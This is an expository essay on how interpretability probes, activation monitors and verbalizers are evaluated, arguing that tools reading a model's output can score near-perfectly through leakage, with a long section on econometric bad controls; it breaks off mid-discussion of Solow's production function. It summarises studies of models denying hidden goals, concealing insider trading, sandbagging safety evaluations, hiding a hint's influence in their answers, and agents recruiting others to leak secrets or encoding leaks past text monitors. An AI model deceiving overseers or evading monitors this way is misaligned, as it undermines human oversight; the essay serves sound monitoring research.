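# Interpretability tools that read a model's own outputs: when high fidelity explains nothing new

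## Probes, monitors and explanations, and what each is given to read

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained model produces its outputs. Engineers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, so its procedures lie somewhere in those numbers rather than in code that someone wrote. Some interpretability tools are small classifiers that take the model's internal numbers as input. Others give a description in words or pair the model with a simpler one. Because there is no list of the true causes of a model's behaviour, researchers usually test a tool by whether it correctly predicts something the model did. How informative a high score is depends heavily on what information went into the prediction.

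### One question, followed through a model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines what happens inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user asks for the sum of 36 and 59.

The user's text is the *prompt*. The model cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that do arithmetic on them. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*. In the usual design, each layer adds its result to a running total called the *residual stream*. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), an engineering paper on running probes in live systems, the residual stream is now the standard place to take readings. When a model was asked for 36 + 59, Anthropic found two parallel computations. One estimates the size of the answer and the other works out the last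 digit, and together they give 95. The user sees only the *output*, "95".

If the user then asks how the model got there, it describes the schoolbook method with the carried 1. That reply is a *self-report*, and here it doesn't match what the researchers found inside. Anthropic's guess is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do sums separately, with no such guide. (The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the two paths may not be the whole story either.)

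Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This *visible reasoning* sometimes reflects the computation behind the answer, but not always. When Anthropic gave Claude a hard problem along with a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, writing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. Visible reasoning and the answer text can also differ on what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and ran them through 12 reasoning models. Where a hint had changed the answer, a keyword search, which is a crude measure, found some acknowledgement of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the answer texts.

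Some terms need fixing here. The output is whatever text or action the model produces, including its final answer. A self-report is the part of the output in which the model describes its own state, confidence, reasons or conduct. It gets a name of its own because it often comes later, and because people are tempted to treat it as evidence about everything that came before. The *transcript* is the whole visible record: prompt, any visible reasoning, and output. The letters are:

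- X, the prompt
- H, the activations
- O, the output
- R, the self-report
- Y, the *target*, meaning the property that a tool is supposed to predict

In the causal chain X → H → O → R, the prompt (X) sets off the activations (H), which produce the output (O), and the model later writes a self-report (R) with that output in its context. There may also be a direct arrow from H to R, if the activations shape the report by some route other than the output. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, makes this distinction one of the criteria for introspection. A report counts as introspective only if it is accurate, if it would have changed had the internal state been different, and if the internal state's influence did not pass through the model's own outputs. A model that has written three odd paragraphs about bridges can report an obsession with bridges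 through H → O → R, just by rereading them as any outside reader could.

The contents of H depend on when the activations are recorded. A language model produces its text one token at a time and takes each token back in as input for the next, so activations recorded after the answer carry the answer. A tool that reads activations from the end of a reply therefore has O as well, in numerical form, even if it is never given the text.

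### Probes and monitors

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a property. In the standard method, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers run labelled text through a trained model, collect the activations at some layer, and train a second, much smaller function to predict the labels from those activations. For example, the original model might classify sentences as positive or negative, while the probe predicts each word's part of speech. The simplest kind of probe is linear, and its score is a weighted sum of the activations, with learned weights. Training the probe doesn't change the original model. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but Belinkov stresses that it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

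Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built a probe that reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and predicts whether a response is deceptive. One of their two training sets paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probe on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming in a safety evaluation. With the alarm threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

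A *monitor* is any system that scores a model's behaviour for a property of interest, from text or from activations. The categories overlap, since a probe becomes a monitor once someone runs it on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces roughly this shift in how probes have been used, from laboratory diagnostics to active safety monitors. These monitors need little extra compute because they reuse computation the model has already done.

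*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of monitor. The text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. The activation monitor is a small network of about 350,000 parameters that reads the first model's activations at every token and predicts whether the current stretch of the conversation is harmful. With both set to flag at most 5% of benign conversations in a calibration set, the activation monitor caught 93.1% of harmful stretches and the text monitor caught 72.7%. The labels came from another language model, which worked through the text of each conversation slowly and with many calls. Harmfulness in this test could therefore be identified from the text alone, so the result does not show that the activations held information the text lacked. The activation monitor's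 advantage was that it could detect harm quickly, after training on many examples.

### Verbalizers and explanation surrogates

Unlike a probe, which returns a number, a *verbalizer* returns words. It is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. The model under study is called the target model, which is unrelated to the target Y. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic presented verbalizers under the name Activation Oracles. One of their tests used a model that had learned to play the game Taboo, giving hints for a secret word without stating it. The researchers took activations from the marker that opens the model's turn, passed them to the oracle, and asked it for the secret word. The score is how often the oracle gets the word right.

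Few questions about activations have an answer key like that. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) instead scores a verbal description by how closely a second network can rebuild the original activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026), a companion article for general readers, reports that Anthropic has already used the method in pre-release audits of two models. It also warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the transcript.

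People hope to get *privileged information* from a verbalizer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for information that one can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting it. A verbalizer might supply this, but it might also just describe the prompt, which everyone can already read, or fill in from its own general knowledge.

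The last kind of tool, the *explanation surrogate*, is older. It is a simpler model, a selection of input features or a written rationale that stands in for the model, and people judge it by whether it reproduces the model's answers. The best-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Suppose a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME makes many copies of the patient's record with some symptoms removed, gets the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions, with the copies closest to the original record counting most. The doctor then sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The surrogate takes the symptoms as input and is fitted to the model's predictions, not to whether the patient actually has the flu.

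*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes feature selection methods in which one network picks out the parts of an input that supposedly matter and a second network predicts the answer from those parts only. The selection gets a good score if the second network predicts correctly.

### Fidelity, AUROC and the text-only baseline

*Fidelity* is the degree to which a tool's predictions agree with the model's outputs. For categorical outputs, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines it as the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same category. For numerical outputs, a common measure is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate accounts for, with 1 as a perfect match. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses this measure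 and treats high fidelity as a sign that the explanation reliably describes the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches a model's predictions. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. It accounted for only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model fitted without the network. So a surrogate can match a model closely and still miss whatever made that model better than a simple one.

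For yes-or-no targets, the usual measure is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the tool scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a monitor scores two replies that a hint changed at 0.9 and 0.4, and two replies that it didn't change at 0.6 and 0.1. The monitor ranks three of the four positive–negative pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The deception probe above scored between 0.96 and 0.999.

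In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) gave four models anecdotes from online forums, asked whether the narrator was in the wrong, and added a hint about which answer the user preferred. The target Y was whether the hint had changed the answer. Asking the model gave AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80, while monitors with access to the model's original computations reached 0.96 to 0.98.

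Those figures need a comparison, because a great deal may be guessable from the words alone. A *text-only baseline* is a predictor that gets the transcript, or a stated part of it, and no activations. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies whether activations foreshadow later events in a story, keeps the comparison fair by cutting off the baseline's text at the exact character where the activation was taken, so that neither predictor uses later text than the other. The paper also notes that beating its text predictors would show an advantage only over those predictors, since a better one might still find the same information in the text.

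In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) score interpretability tools only by how much they improve on predictions made from a transcript alone. An AI agent reads the transcript and estimates whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, then tries again with an interpretability tool. None of the three activation-reading tools they tested improved the agent's predictions.

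### Three questions to ask of a tool

All these tools predict something, but the somethings differ in kind.

- *What will the model output?* Here Y is O itself, or the model's verdict on a slightly altered input. Fidelity scores answer this question.
- *Does the output have some property?* Y is a fact about what the model produced, for instance that it helps an attacker. The cyber-misuse monitor belongs here.
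- *What produced the output?* Y is a fact about the route from X to O, such as whether the hint made the difference.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes much the same distinction between prediction and explanation, and describes interpretability researchers as being in "the explanation business".

The deception probe is harder to classify. Its labels sort responses into honest and deceptive ones, so its target is a property of the output. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues motivate it with a worry about the reasoning behind the output, which might not be benign even when the output looks it.

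Labels for what produced an output are hard to get because no single transcript contains them. Someone has to change something and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the error, but it doesn't show the internal steps through which they caused it. Anthropic looked for steps of that kind when it identified two paths for addition. Both kinds of finding explain what produced the output, at different levels of detail.

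These questions are easy to confuse in a scored test, because the model's answer is often a strong clue to whatever else one wants to know. In the hint example, Oldfield and colleagues count a hint as having changed the answer only if the model gave the hinted answer, and they sensibly dropped every case in which it gave the other one. Suppose they had kept those cases, and that out of 1,000 replies, 500 matched the hint and 250 of those would have been different without it. A rule that only checks whether the answer matches the hint would then get an AUROC of 0.83 on whether the hint changed the answer, even though it uses no information about how the model reached its answers. A probe on activations from the end of the reply could learn the same rule, and that score would not show whether the probe had picked up any trace of the hint's influence.

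## How a tool that reads the output can score almost perfectly and explain nothing

Nobody would mistake a rule that compares an answer with a hint for a discovery about a neural network, but a probe that had learned the same rule might pass for one. The general worry about such scores comes down to a short argument:

1. The output fixes the target: anyone who knows O can work out Y.
2. The tool has the output, as text or in some other form.
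3. So the tool could score perfectly with no information about how the model arrived at the output.
4. So a perfect score is no evidence that the tool has such information.

If Y = g(O) for some function g of the model's output O, and the tool can recover O from what it reads, then it only has to compute g to predict Y. Another model could produce the same outputs by completely different means. O and g(O) would be unchanged, so the tool would score equally well on both models, even though a good explanation would differ between them.

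The argument depends on two assumptions about the test. Either can be false, and you usually can't tell from a headline score whether they hold.

### When the output fixes the target

A fidelity score measures how well a tool recovers the model's output, so a tool that reads the output already has the answer. The output usually isn't enough to determine how the model produced it. Lie detection is an intermediate case, because some lies can be identified from the transcript alone and others can't.

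In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They call such a falsehood *contextual* if it contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a tool the model just used, so any competent reader can label it from the text. They call a falsehood *introspective* if the label depends on what this particular model believes. Their best example is a pair of fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have identical structure, yet the probe still told the two sets apart with an AUROC of 0.995. The output doesn't determine which denials are lies, so the probe's high score can't be explained by its simply reading the output.

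The researchers also tried a baseline that needs no probe. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the admitting and denying replies. Across eight models with hidden goals, this baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. So the information was missing from the text but present in the model's next-word probabilities, one step before the output. Anyone with access to those probabilities could have got about as much without a probe.

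The probes may be good lie detectors, but their scores on two other tests that the same paper classes as introspective are weaker evidence of access to a model's beliefs than the result on hidden goals. In one, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers by reading them, so a reader who knew the facts could recover the labels from the text. The test does make sense for the overseer the researchers had in mind, whose only text monitors share the censorship. In the other, the researchers picked questions that a model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten, added a hint to make it switch, and sorted the replies by whether the model kept its original answer. They removed replies that mentioned the answer key, but the prompt apparently still contained the hint, since the follow-up question refers to it, so someone could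 sort most of the replies by comparing them with the hint.

The output also doesn't determine whether a hint changed an answer, since that depends on how the model answers in a second run without the hint. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives other examples, such as whether a reply leaked another customer's data and whether a model behaves differently when it believes someone is watching.

### A thousand runs with a hint

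Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint in the prompt. The hint changes the answer in 300 runs. The model says so in 60 of those runs and in no other runs.

| | Hint changed the answer | Hint made no difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports the hint's influence | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Model does not report it | 240 | 700 | 940 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

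Suppose an engineer wants a tool that detects the hint's influence. To find the 300 changed answers, the engineer would have to run every question again without the hint, several times if the answers vary by chance. Collecting the model's admissions takes no extra runs, so the engineer trains the tool to match the self-report instead. The tool learns to match it on every question, which is 100% fidelity to the self-report.

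The tool is poor at detecting changed answers. It finds 60 of the 300, or 20%, and its AUROC for change is 0.60. It is right about change in 760 runs (the 60 admissions plus the 700 runs where the hint made no difference), or 76%, but answering "no change" every time would be right in 70%. Among the 940 runs that it marks as unchanged, the hint had changed the answer in 240, about one in four.

It helps to set this tool beside two others, one that always answers "no change" and one that is always right about the change.

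| Tool | Fidelity to the self-report | Right about change | Changed answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the self-report | 100% | 76% | 20% |
| Always answers "no change" | 94% | 70% | 0% |
| Always right about change | 76% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect detector has the lowest fidelity, below even a tool that never detects anything, because it disagrees with the self-report in exactly the 240 runs where the self-report leaves something out. An engineer who chose a tool by fidelity would reject the only good one.

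An admission rate of 20% is pessimistic but not unreasonable. The 12 reasoning models that Young tested acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of effective hints in their visible reasoning, depending on the model. Young also cites earlier results of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The measured rate also depends on how cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

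The copying tool would do much better with a model that reported 270 of the 300 changes. It would find 90% of them and be right in 97% of runs. But its fidelity would still be 100%, so the engineer can't tell from the fidelity score which of the two situations they are in.

### How the output gets into the tool

The engineer in the example at least chose to use self-reports. Often the output gets into a tool without anyone intending it.

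In the most obvious case, the tool receives the answer as input, as when a language model reads the whole transcript before explaining the answer. Some feature-selection explanations pass on the predicted answer less visibly, through the choice of features.

A probe can also score well by using only the content of the output if researchers record the activations after the answer is finished. A language model that processes a finished text computes activations from that text whether or not it wrote it. For *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, researchers fed records of agents powered by Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on Gemini's records. GLM had no part in what Gemini did, so the probe can only have used what the record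 conveys to a reader, and its score doesn't show what happened inside Gemini. The paper claims only a detectable signal associated with judged falsification, and it reports that at a 1% false-alarm rate on neutral turns the probe caught just 18.9% of the positive cases.

Probing a model before it answers only partly solves this problem. Just before the model writes its answer, its activations may already determine what the answer will be, so a probe at that point can predict the output and apply the same rule to the prediction.

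Labels are a third way for the output to determine the target. If a judge reads each reply and marks whether it is "deceptive", the label is a function of the reply, even if the researcher hopes to measure an intention. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) describes the general fault as feature-to-target leakage. Its example is a researcher who clusters data by its features and then uses those features to predict the clusters. The paper notes that it is valid to train such a classifier for use on new data. The mistake is to treat its accuracy as a finding about something other than the clusters.

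Finally, if every deceptive example in a dataset follows the same template, a tool can recognise the template. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared probes for malicious prompts with Naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words and short word sequences. Using single words and pairs, the classifiers got between 84% and 100% of cases right, mostly above 95%, which was close to the probes' accuracy. That study concerned prompts, but templated replies would create the same problem.

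Researchers can block this last route with some care. Hollinsworth and colleagues built much of their training data by following an honest or a dishonest reply with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the response "Yes" or "No", using all four combinations. "Yes" is true after an honest reply and a lie after a dishonest one, so neither the first reply nor the final "Yes" or "No" reveals the label by itself. The two together still do, because these are contextual falsehoods.

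### What a perfect score leaves open

If the output determines the target and the tool can read the output, the tool can score perfectly without any information about the model's internals. It might use such information anyway, but a perfect score is not evidence that it does. A result supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first, and here a tool with real insight and a tool with none would both score perfectly.

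This reasoning assumes that g is easy to compute, which isn't always true. The text of a long mathematical proof determines whether the proof is valid, but you can't work out its validity from a weighted sum of the word counts. If a linear probe on a model's activations could distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, the model had probably computed their validity and represented it in a form the probe could read. The probe's success would then be evidence about the model's computation, even though the text completely determines the target. So line 4 of the argument holds only for targets that an equally simple tool could compute from the output alone.

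Other tests can sometimes separate hypotheses that the score can't. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, tested the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on false statements that deceive nobody. The model spoke sarcastically, played a game of giving only wrong answers, role-played a medieval peasant, or recited or translated a deceptive line on request. The probes often raised false alarms, which suggests that they respond at least partly to falsehood or to a style of talk. Their original high scores didn't show whether they were responding to these or to an intention to deceive.

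### Leakage

Machine learning has an established name for a score that rises because a predictor had information it should not have had. The standard definition of *leakage* comes from Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*: it is the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Everything turns on "legitimately", and the definition settles what is legitimate by asking what the model is for. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, spells this out as three things to specify: the time of the prediction, the population and the intended use. Under the heading of label leakage it includes predictors that contain the target, a deterministic proxy for it, or information from after the outcome. (Kaufman and colleagues also describe leakage with causal graphs, which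 brings it close to what econometricians call a bad control.)

Claudia Perlich, one of the paper's authors, described a typical case in the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Predictive Models on Random Data*. In a competition to detect breast cancer from medical images, adding the patients' ID numbers improved the predictions by about 30%. The numbers were supposedly random, but the organisers had pooled data from four sites, including a screening centre, where few patients had cancer, and a treatment centre, where many did. The ID indicated which site a patient came from. The average grey level of the images also indicated the site, because each site had calibrated its machine differently.

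Two lessons carry over to interpretability tools. First, deleting the offending column may not remove the information. Withholding the transcript from a probe is a bit like deleting the patient ID, if the activations still contain the answer. Second, testing on held-out data doesn't expose leakage, since the held-out data have the same flaw. Perlich advises knowing the field well enough to notice when a result is too good. When a colleague's model gave some people a 90% chance of clicking on an advertisement, Perlich knew something was wrong, because nobody's clicking is that predictable. Researchers have no such sense of how predictable a language model's motives are, so an AUROC of 0.99 may not make them suspicious.

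Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 329 papers in all (294 in the version they published in 2023). They sort leakage into eight types under three headings:

- *No clean separation of training and test data.* Researchers may have no test set at all, process the two sets together, choose features using both, or leave duplicates across them.
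- *Features that are not legitimate.* This heading has no subtypes, because they think the judgement depends too much on the problem.
- *A test set that doesn't match the scientific claim.* It may include data from before the training period, cases that depend on the training cases (such as the same patients), or a biased sample.

A tool that reads the output usually belongs under the second heading. Kapoor and Narayanan's example there is a study that predicted hypertension and used anti-hypertensive drugs as a feature. According to *Data leakage*, a UCSB Library teaching page, the model used 80 features to predict hypertension within the following year, and its developers had already deployed it in Maine. Taking the drugs is excellent evidence of hypertension, but a doctor has prescribed them only because someone already made the diagnosis.

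*controlling leaks*, an article on Statistics.com, describes a similar case in dermatology, where a model learned to spot malignant moles by the ruler in the photograph. Doctors had put rulers only beside moles they already suspected, so the model's accuracy came, in effect, from the doctors' opinions. A probe that has learned to read a model's self-report has the same problem, except that the self-report may be much less reliable than a dermatologist's opinion.

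To see how much damage leakage can do, Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex machine-learning models seemed to beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. They found leakage in every paper that reported such an advantage. In one of them, by a different Kaufman and colleagues, the features included proxies for the outcome, and the accuracy was near perfect. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. They add that nobody could have found these errors from the papers alone, without the code and data. The same is probably true of many probing results, since to check for leakage a reader has to know at which token the researchers took the activations, what text came before it, who wrote the labels, and what information they used to write them.

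### What a tool may legitimately read

Whether reading the model's output counts as cheating depends on what people claim the tool does, just as whether a photograph's background is a spurious cue depends on the task. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) gives the example of a background that is spurious for one task but informative when the task is to tell day from night.

A filter that blocks harmful text might run after the model has written a reply and before the user sees it. The filter's purpose is to judge that reply, so it can read every word without leakage, and a perfect score from the text alone is a good result. Both assumptions of the argument still hold, and so does its conclusion that the score shows nothing about how the model came to write the reply, but nobody claimed that it did. If a company instead says that its filter can stop harmful replies before the model writes them,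 the finished reply is information from the future, and a test that includes it can't support that claim.

A probe for hidden motives is a harder case. If researchers test it on transcripts in which some models confess to a secret goal, and it flags those transcripts, the flags are correct and the confessions are real evidence. But the probe is meant to find motives that a model has not disclosed, and when someone needs it, there will be no confession to read. So flagging a confession should not count as a discovery by the probe. In the invented example, this rule would exclude the 60 admitted cases and score a tool only on the other 240, and the tool that copied the self-report found none of those.

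Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal test passes this check because the models deny their goals in both the lies and the honest answers, but it still has a selection problem. The researchers kept a lie only if a monitor that read the model's reasoning had flagged it, and kept an honest denial only if the monitor had not. They had a good reason for this, since they needed some assurance that the model was knowingly lying, and they removed the reasoning before using the probe. But the remaining cases may be unusually clear. Kapoor and Narayanan report a similar problem in autism studies, where dropping borderline cases probably made the diagnosis look easier than it is.

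Another result from the hidden-goal test shows that it can be unclear whether there is a lie to detect. One model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free-tier users. When it denied the goal to a business customer, the probe detected the lie almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When it made the same denial to a free-tier user, the AUROC fell to 0.75 and the probe flagged 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may in some sense not believe that it has the goal. If so, the probe is right not to flag these denials as lies, but an auditor who examined only the free tier would still miss the goal.

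### Redundant tools that are still worth having

A practical engineer may object that this standard is too strict, because if a tool reliably flags bad behaviour, it shouldn't matter that someone reading the transcript could have done the same.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter if a probe provides no information beyond what is in the text. Reading transcripts with a large language model is expensive, and Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that probes can match such monitors at a fraction of the cost. For this use, agreement with a text monitor is desirable because it makes the probe a cheaper substitute.

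A claim that a tool gives *earlier* warning needs more evidence. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests this kind of warning in scenarios where one AI agent tries to recruit another into leaking secrets, and a probe is meant to catch the leak before the recruited agent acts. The researchers acknowledge that the leaks are exact strings, which an ordinary output filter would catch. But the filter works only after the agent has written the string, so a probe that fires before then gives the system time to intervene. To support a claim of early warning, researchers have to take every activation from before the act and count a warning only if it arrives in time. They don't have to show why the agent gave in, and the paper leaves open what its probe reads.

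The remaining defence of probes is that text may stop being readable. An agent could reword or encode a secret, or developers could build models that no longer reason in plain language. A probe might keep working when text monitors fail, and this may be the best reason to invest in probes now. But a high score on readable text is weak evidence that a probe would keep working, because the score may have come from the wording that would disappear. *Pre-Crime* says that a probe would matter most for reworded or encoded leaks, and that it did not test any.

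## Bad controls: what goes wrong when a regression includes an outcome

If a tool may just be reading the model's output, one remedy is to hold the output fixed by comparing only cases in which the model gave the same output. Whether this is a good idea depends on what you want to know. Econometricians have long faced the same choice, because holding the wrong variable fixed in a regression can lead to badly mistaken conclusions about causes.

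A regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables, and the weights are its *coefficients*. If an economist regresses wages on years of schooling, the coefficient is the average difference in wages between people one year of schooling apart. This may not be the effect of schooling, since people with more schooling may also have better-educated parents. So the economist adds the parents' education as a *control*, and the coefficient becomes the average difference between people one year of schooling apart whose parents had the same education. Economists who have done this successfully a few times may be tempted to control for everything in the dataset.

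### College, occupation and earnings

The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke gave the standard warning against controlling for an outcome. They call a variable a *bad control* if it is itself an outcome of the cause under study, and write that bad controls "might just as well be dependent variables too". *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) quotes this passage and builds on it.

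In Angrist and Pischke's example, college graduates earn more than non-graduates and also tend to have different jobs. A degree helps people get white-collar jobs, so occupation is one of its results. That makes occupation a bad control, even though comparing graduates and non-graduates within the same kind of job might seem fairer.

Suppose a lottery sends half of a population to college, and the degree has no effect on anyone's pay. Half the people in each group are exceptional and earn $70,000 a year, and the rest earn $50,000. Every graduate gets a white-collar job, but only the exceptional non-graduates do. Graduates and non-graduates both earn $60,000 on average, so a simple comparison correctly shows no effect. Among white-collar workers, though, graduates average $60,000 and non-graduates $70,000, so controlling for occupation makes the degree appear to lower pay by $10,000 a year.

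The lottery made the two groups comparable, but controlling for occupation makes them differ again, because white-collar workers without a degree are unusual. We also can't read the comparison as the part of the effect that occupation doesn't explain. In Angrist and Pischke's data on American men, a year of schooling is associated with about 8.7% higher wages after controlling for family background and a test score. Adding occupation lowers this to 6.6%, and they say the drop is hard to interpret because it may come entirely from this kind of selection.

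### Holding a mediator fixed

Cinelli and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which controls are bad. An arrow from one variable to another means the first may directly affect the second. Parental education has arrows to both schooling and wages, so controlling for it removes a misleading association between them. A *mediator* lies on the path from the cause to the outcome, as in college → occupation → earnings. Controlling for a mediator blocks that path, which removes some or all of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

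The same thing can happen inside a language model. Suppose a model has an internal feature F, a pattern in its activations that makes it more likely to agree with the user. O is whether the reply agrees, and Y is whether a judge who reads the reply labels it as flattery. Researchers switch F on in a random half of 1,000 runs. The model agrees in 90% of runs with F on and 10% of runs with F off. Whether F is on or off, the judge labels as flattery 90% of the replies that agree and 10% of those that don't. The table gives the expected number of replies labeled as flattery.

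| | Model agrees | Model disagrees | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F on | 405 of 450 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |
| F off | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 450 (10%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

Switching F on raises the rate of flattery by 64 points, from 18% to 82%. Within either of the first two columns, F makes no difference, so a researcher who controlled for the output would wrongly report that F has no effect on flattery. This matches the general formula Cinelli and colleagues give for linear models. The total effect is the product of the two arrows' strengths, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and F's coefficient falls to exactly zero once the regression includes the mediator.

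Controlling for an imperfect measure of the mediator hides part of the effect, even if that measure has no influence on the outcome. Suppose the researcher has lost the replies and has only the model's later self-report of whether it agreed, which is right 90% of the time. The self-report doesn't influence the judge, but controlling for it hides some of the effect of F. Among runs with the same self-report, the rate of flattery still differs by 39 points between F on and F off.

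Holding the reply fixed shows whether F affects the judge's label by any other route. In this example it doesn't, so zero is the correct answer to that question. Cinelli and colleagues call an effect by these other routes a *direct effect*, as opposed to the total effect.

### Holding a collider fixed

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, shown in a causal diagram with an arrow coming in from each. Two unrelated causes can become related once we hold their common effect fixed.

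Suppose a model refuses exactly those requests that mention a weapon, ask for someone's home address, or both. Half of all requests mention a weapon and half ask for an address, independently, so knowing whether a request does one doesn't help you predict whether it does the other. The refusals include three of the four equally common combinations, leaving out only the requests that do neither. If a refused request asks for an address, the probability that it also mentions a weapon is 1/2. If it doesn't ask for an address, the probability that it mentions a weapon is 1, because nothing else could have caused the refusal.

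Collecting a dataset of refusals is enough to make this mistake, even without a regression. Cinelli and colleagues give a well-known case from epidemiology. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, the babies of non-smokers die more often. A small baby whose mother doesn't smoke must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and those causes may be more dangerous than smoking. The reversal therefore probably doesn't mean that smoking protects small babies.

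The output can be both a mediator and a collider. In the flattery example, suppose the judge also sees the user's messages, and a needy tone makes the model more likely to agree and the judge more likely to see flattery. Among replies that agree, those with F off will more often have followed a needy message than those with F on. Holding the reply fixed then doesn't give even the direct effect of F, unless the researcher also controls for the user's tone.

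Angrist and Pischke advise paying attention to timing, since variables fixed before the cause are generally good controls. Cinelli and colleagues object that this rule is neither necessary nor sufficient. In one of their counterexamples, researchers test whether one person's civic engagement spreads to another, using only pairs of people who were already friends. Friendship may depend on both people's personalities, which also affect their engagement, so it is a collider, and restricting the data to friends can introduce bias even though the friendship came first. Conversely, controlling for a by-product of the cause introduces no bias if the by-product has no connection to the outcome, even though it comes later. The timing rule is still a decent default for language models, because researchers know the exact order of the computation, whereas economists often have to guess the order of events.

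### A near-perfect fit that follows from accounting

The problem so far has been a wrong coefficient. A regression can also fit extremely well for reasons unrelated to its subject, and the best-known example comes from a dispute about economic growth.

A *production function* is a formula for how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. In 1957 Robert Solow estimated one for the United States using the Cobb-Douglas form, in which output per worker is proportional to capital per worker raised to a fixed power. His formula accounted for 99.92% of the variation in the adjusted data. Shaikh (1974), in *Laws of Production and Laws of Algebra*, argued that the fit followed from bookkeeping.

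The value of output equals wages plus profits, by definition. Per worker, this is

q = w + rk,

where q is output, w is the wage, r is the rate of profit and k is capital. If s is the share of profits in output, the identity implies that

growth of q = [(1 − s) × growth of w + s × growth of r] + s × growth of k.

Solow's method subtracts the last term from output growth and calls the remainder technical change, so technical change is just the part in brackets. It then removes technical change from the output series and looks at how the adjusted output depends on capital.

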